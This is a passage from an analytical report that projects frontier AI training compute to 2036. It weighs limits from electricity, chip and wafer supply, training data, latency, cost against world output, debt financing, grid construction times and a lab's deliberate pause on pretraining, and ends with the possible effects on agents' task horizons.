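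In the study's central case, AI data centres in the United States have 30 GW of capacity in 2030. The best-supplied company controls a third of that and can put 80% of its share, or 8 GW, into one training run.

Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts, which would give OpenAI the study's 2030 capacity three years early. But the 80% share for the largest run looks too high. According to a later Epoch AI analysis, training, experiments and inference each take about a third of AI's electricity. If a company can use only a third of its capacity for its largest run, it needs 18 GW in total for a 6 GW run. If OpenAI had 12 GW at the end of 2027, it would reach 18 GW by early 2030 by growing just 1.2× a year.

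The computing capacity of the largest single site, however, is expected to grow more slowly than it has recently. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected xAI's Colossus 2 to become the largest site in July, with 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and no site to pass it until October 2027. Meta's Hyperion would then lead in January 2028 with 3.7 million. From Colossus 2 to Hyperion, the largest site's capacity would grow about 2.2× a year, compared with 3.3× a year since August 2024.

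If Meta used all of Hyperion for nine months at 40% of peak 8-bit speed, it could complete a training run of 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about a third of the study's figure of 2 × 10²⁹. Reaching the full figure under the same conditions would take 10.5 million H100-equivalents. A single site could start such a run in spring 2030 if the record for computing capacity at one site grew 1.6× a year after Hyperion. Companies could also link several sites, and Epoch AI thought the connections would be cheap compared with the chips.

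Electricity limits growth much more over ten years than over four. The power used for frontier training has grown 2.2× a year, according to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026). Astra's 100,000 chips would draw about 0.2 GW. Ten more years of growth at that rate would bring this to roughly 560 GW, more than the 477 GW the United States generated on average in 2023.

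Some companies hope to avoid the limits on the ground by putting data centres in orbit. At the price SpaceX hopes to reach, launching 1 GW of satellites would cost about $2 billion, which is little compared with the $35 billion to $60 billion for a 1 GW site on Earth. But chips in a training run constantly exchange results, and satellites with laser links to four or six neighbours can't do this nearly as fast as racks with dense cabling. Van Berkel concludes that orbit may suit inference but is unlikely to be competitive for training frontier models.

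### Chips

Epoch AI's 2024 study assumed that manufacturers would make 30% to 100% more AI chips each year and that chips would get 44% faster each year. At those rates, the computing power sold would grow 1.9× to 2.9× a year. It has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, in the upper half of that range.

The study estimates that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If one laboratory could get at most a fifth of the world's chips, the world would need about 100 million. Manufacturers had sold 20 million by the end of 2025. If sales keep growing 2.5× a year, the total will pass 100 million during 2027. Even if sales stopped growing after 2026, the total would pass 100 million in 2028. A chip shortage therefore looks less likely to prevent a run of this size than it did in 2024, although laboratories may still struggle to get enough chips.

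Supply could grow so fast partly because AI chips started as a small part of the chip industry. The 2 million H100s expected in 2024 needed only about 5% of the capacity of one advanced production process at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. The shortages were in packaging (joining processors to memory) and in the memory itself. Manufacturers could relieve them by expanding packaging and memory production and diverting wafers from phones and other products.

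Chipmakers can divert wafers from other products only until AI chips use them all. If computing power sold grows 2.5× a year and chips get 44% faster each year, the number of chips grows about 1.7× a year. TSMC's wafer capacity grew only 8% a year from 2014 to 2023. At those rates, AI chips would go from using 5% of the process's wafers to using all of them in about six years, or around 2030. This is a rough calculation, because newer chips use more silicon and TSMC has several advanced processes. Once AI chips use most of the wafers, their number can grow only as fast as factories expand. If wafer capacity kept growing 8% a year and chips kept getting 44% faster, computing power sold would grow about 1.6× a year. Epoch AI thought heavier investment might raise wafer growth to 27% a year, which would allow about 1.8×.

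### Data and latency

The study estimated that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, and assumed 20 training tokens per parameter. At that ratio, 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would train a model with 41 trillion parameters on 820 trillion tokens, so developers would need images, video or repeated text as well.

Recent models use far more data for their size. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens, about 670 for each active parameter. At that ratio, the 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP run would need 4.7 quadrillion tokens, more than nine times the text on the web. Developers could train a larger model on fewer tokens, but the larger model would cost more to run.

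AI developers could also generate their own training data. Epoch AI estimated that generating a full set of good synthetic text would take about as much compute as training on it, which would double the total. Reinforcement learning (RL) already relies on such text. If RL used half the compute in a 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP run, as it seems to have for Grok 4, pretraining at 20 tokens per parameter would need about 580 trillion tokens. Data is still the most uncertain of the four constraints, with a range of more than three orders of magnitude.

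Latency matters only for larger runs. Training processes text in batches and must finish one before starting the next. Each batch takes a minimum time, because signals must pass through every layer of the model and between chips. Larger batches would reduce the number needed, but beyond a certain size the benefit is small. A run with a fixed deadline can therefore complete only a limited number of batches, however many chips it has.

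Epoch AI put the resulting ceiling between 3 × 10³⁰ and 1 × 10³² FLOP. Starting from Astra and growing 5× a year, the largest run would reach the bottom of this range in 2031 and the top in late 2033. After ten years it would reach 9 × 10³³ FLOP, about 90 times the top of the range. Better hardware can raise the ceiling, and Epoch AI suggested connecting larger groups of chips closely, as Nvidia's 72-chip racks now do.

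### Cost against world output

If the cost of a frontier run keeps growing 3.5× a year, it will rise about 276,000-fold in ten years. The table starts from the rough estimate of $0.9 billion for Astra at 2025 rental prices and compares the rising cost with world output, assumed constant at $120 trillion a year.

| September of | Cost of the largest run | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.9 billion | 0.0008% |
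| 2028 | $11 billion | 0.009% |
| 2030 | $135 billion | 0.1% |
| 2032 | $1.7 trillion | 1.4% |
| 2034 | $20 trillion | 17% |
| 2036 | $250 trillion | 207% |

The starting cost has little effect on the dates in the table. At the $2.74 an hour that customers paid for an H100 in October 2026, Astra would have cost about $1.8 billion, and every date would be less than seven months earlier. Even if world output doubled by 2036, the last run would still cost more than everything the world produced that year.

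If the largest training run in 2036 could cost 1% of today's world output, or $1.2 trillion, spending on the largest run could grow 2.05× a year until then. With price-performance improving 1.35× a year, training compute could grow 2.8× a year, or about 27,000-fold over the decade. With a limit of 0.1%, or $120 billion, compute could grow 2.2× a year, or about 2,700-fold. The lower limit seems more realistic without an economic transformation, since all AI capital spending is now close to 1% of world output.

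### Whether investors will pay

AI companies' revenue has so far grown faster than sceptics expected. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue was $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*). Anthropic's annualized revenue was reportedly $65 billion at the end of July, and its compute spending in the third quarter was close to $40 billion a year. Revenue on that scale can support much larger compute purchases, though it also has to cover staff and other costs.

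Anthropic has also shown that a laboratory can get chips without raising the money to buy them itself. In November 2025, when it earned less than $9 billion a year, it announced plans to invest $50 billion in computing infrastructure. In a case study of the deals that followed, Epoch AI identified nearly $50 billion of debt. Investors committed $34.5 billion of this to a separate company that buys more than 1 GW of Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Another $15.2 billion pays for data centres at five sites. Anthropic's other large commitments include up to $15 billion a year to rent computers from xAI.

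Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. But lenders mostly relied on companies other than Anthropic. Broadcom, which supplies the chips with Google, promised to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt. Google gave similar, partial support for the data centres. Only $4.5 billion, about 9% of the total, had no such backing, and lenders charged 8.5% interest on it, compared with 5.75% on the largest backed portion. (The backed lenders also get repaid first, so Broadcom's promise accounts for only part of that difference.)

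Broadcom and its partners want to use the same structure for more than 20 GW of computers by 2028. At the cost per gigawatt of Anthropic's deals, that would cost about $900 billion. The suppliers' promises become less reassuring as they grow, because Broadcom would have to pay out just as it lost a major customer.

The Bank of England has a similar worry about the whole market. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) reports that the Bank warned in late November that AI financing had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds during the year. They needed to borrow because their AI capital spending for 2026 was expected to reach nearly $700 billion, according to Axios. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a June finding that capital spending at five of these companies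 was about to exceed their operating cash flow.

Shareholders had already become nervous. The Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy US share index, fell 5.5% on November 5, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026) reports that an index of chip companies fell by a quarter over October and November.

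This is consistent with Epoch AI's conclusion about the near term, since Anthropic's lenders have already committed their money and the sites due in 2027 are under construction. Expensive credit or lower share prices would mainly reduce companies' next orders, so they might not affect training runs until 2028 or later. Growth over the rest of the decade depends on lenders and shareholders agreeing to much larger sums every year.

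### Construction times and deliberate delay

Spending more can't shorten every delay in supplying power. Epoch AI estimated that powering the chips would cost only about 40% as much as the chips themselves by 2030, even if developers had to pay for new power plants. Gas and solar plants take less than two years to build, but new plants in the United States have recently waited five years on average for a grid connection. Electrical transformers can take two years to arrive, and transmission lines typically take ten years, so a line that a utility starts planning now may not carry power until 2036.

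Developers avoid some of these waits by buying sites that already have power. Anthropic's data centres come from several developers, each with its own grid connections and permits, so the developers can build in parallel. This works as long as there are enough suitable sites. A laboratory that wants a 6 GW run in 2030 probably has to arrange much of the electricity by 2027, before it knows whether its next two models will earn enough to justify it.

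Laboratories can also choose to delay training. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continued. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

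A single delay has little effect on a decade of growth because it doesn't compound. If compute grows 5× a year, a six-week delay to a run lowers the trend by 17% on any given date. Repeated delays would matter more. If each year's worth of growth took six weeks longer, growth would fall from 5× to 4.2× a year, and the ten-year total from 9.8 million-fold to about 1.9 million-fold. These estimates overstate the effect if companies keep installing chips during the delays, since the postponed runs could then use larger clusters.

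### Projections to 2030 and 2035

Forecasts that allow for these limits differ mainly in their estimates of how much companies will invest. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) has three scenarios for the cost of the chips and other hardware in the largest training cluster in 2030.

| Scenario | Cost in 2030 | Why | Growth in investment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
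| Conservative | $30 billion | AI progress disappoints and companies only finish clusters already under construction | none |
| Median | $200 billion | investment keeps growing about 3× a year | 20% a year |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | investors expect widespread automation soon | 30% a year |

With the same chips and run length, the aggressive scenario's largest run would be 33 times the size of the conservative one's.

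The conservative scenario already looks too low. At the prices buyers paid Nvidia in late 2025, the 3.7 million H100-equivalents at Meta's Hyperion site would cost about $62 billion. They would still cost $34 billion if price-performance improves 1.35× a year in the two years before the site is complete. If Meta finishes on time, it would therefore pass the conservative figure for 2030 in January 2028.

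The median scenario is more informative about the full decade. Once investment grows only 20% a year and price-performance improves 1.35× a year, compute grows about 1.6× a year. If the largest run reached 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP at the end of 2030 and then grew at that rate, it would reach about 3 × 10³⁰ in September 2036. That is a little over 3,000 times Astra's training compute, compared with 9.8 million times after ten years of 5× annual growth.

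Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, expects a similar slowdown slightly earlier. His *Slowdown After 2028* argues that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029, so progress that used to take six years would take 20 to 25. Growth of 4× to 5× a year, for example, would fall to 1.4× to 1.7×. Nesov has since estimated that the largest run of 2028 will use about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, assuming 3 GW of chips for three months, and that runs will pass 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2031. This implies growth of about 2.2× a year, so he has become less pessimistic about the years just after 2028.

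These slower rates are close to the 1.6× to 1.8× that wafer production might allow once AI chips dominate it. Epoch AI and Nesov both reason from limits on power, chips and money, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation. But it suggests that growth after 2030 could be far below the historical trend even if nothing goes badly wrong.

In *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, Sharma (2026) instead extends growth rates to 2035 and works out what they would require. The projection starts at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026, a third of the estimate for Astra.

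| Scenario | Yearly growth | Largest run in 2035 (FLOP) | Improvement needed in chips' energy efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 3.5× | 2 × 10³¹ | about 100× |
| Better | 4.2× | 1 × 10³² | about 1,000× |
| Optimistic | 10× | 3 × 10³⁵ | 1 million× to 10 million× |

The last column assumes that the energy for the largest run also grows 100-fold to 1,000-fold. Sharma treats the optimistic scenario as a stress test because it comes close to the thermodynamic limits of ordinary computing. Sharma calls the other two scenarios feasible with "substantial but not unprecedented" progress.

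A 100-fold improvement seems generous. According to Epoch AI's 2024 study, the efficiency of training chips improved about 1.28× a year from 2010 to 2024, which compounds to only ninefold in nine years. The run in the current scenario would need about 10 GW for nine months with a 100-fold improvement, but about 110 GW with a ninefold one, almost a quarter of average US electricity generation. Even growth of 3.5× a year to 2035 therefore requires chips to improve much faster than they have.

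### What slower compute growth would do to AI agents

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how a slowdown in compute growth would affect agents' time horizons, the length of tasks they can do. In the paper's model, time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and compute for experiments limits how fast efficiency improves. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. If the model is right, the two rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute (on a logarithmic scale) would halve that of time horizons.

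OpenAI projects that compute growth will slow from about 2028. In an analysis based on that projection, agents would reach a 50% success rate on one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay for an 80% success rate would be seven years, because agents reach that level later and more of the wait falls in the slow period.

As a test, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share the same algorithms. Time horizons rose with compute at similar rates in both families, but levelled off somewhat at the highest levels of compute. The researchers don't consider this evidence decisive.

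Recent data fit the model poorly. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose about 1.6× in 2025, which would buy roughly 2.2× as much computation. METR's newer estimate has time horizons growing tenfold a year, much faster than before. At that rate, agents would go from GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes to one-month tasks by mid-2027. Progress can outpace compute for a while, so the 2033 forecast is probably too late. Compute could still become the main limit later if the recent gains came from one-time improvements such as the move to RL.

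### If AI speeds up the economy

All the financial limits are based on an economy that grows at roughly its usual rate. Epoch AI argues that this rate could change if AI replaced most human labour. Workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year, so investors might spend trillions of dollars to capture part of that. In standard economic models, full automation could make growth at least ten times faster. AI companies would then have more customers and a richer world to borrow from.

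If the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic kept tripling every year, it would match today's world economy in about six years. You and Bye use this extrapolation, which they don't consider a reasonable forecast, to show that either revenue growth slows within six years or AI transforms the economy. Growth may have slowed somewhat during 2026. By their figures, revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter and then took about four months to double again.

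For several years, compute can grow faster than the economy by taking a larger share of it. If the cost of the largest training run grew 3.5× a year, it would reach 1% of today's world output in the middle of 2032. After that, if the share stayed constant, spending could grow only as fast as output. The table shows the economic growth that continued growth in spending would then require.

| Yearly growth in training compute | Economic growth needed, price-performance improving 1.35× a year | Economic growth needed, price-performance doubling every year |
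|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 85% a year | 25% a year |
| 3.5× | 159% a year | 75% a year |
| 5× | 270% a year | 150% a year |

World output normally grows about 3% a year. Growth of 30% a year would be unprecedented for the world as a whole, but it would support compute growth of only about 1.8× a year if spending on compute stayed a constant share of output and price-performance improved at its usual rate. If 30% growth began immediately, world output would rise almost 14-fold by 2036, and a $250 trillion training run would still cost 15% of that year's output.

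Faster improvement in chips would help more. If the economy grew 30% a year and price-performance doubled annually, compute could grow 2.6× a year, slightly faster than chip sales grow now. AI might make this possible by designing better chips, or by running robots that build factories and power plants more quickly. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists research automation among the most credible reasons for a departure from current trends, along with changes in investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy. But automation would have to come early to sustain the trend for ten years, because new factories, power plants and grid connections would take years to build.
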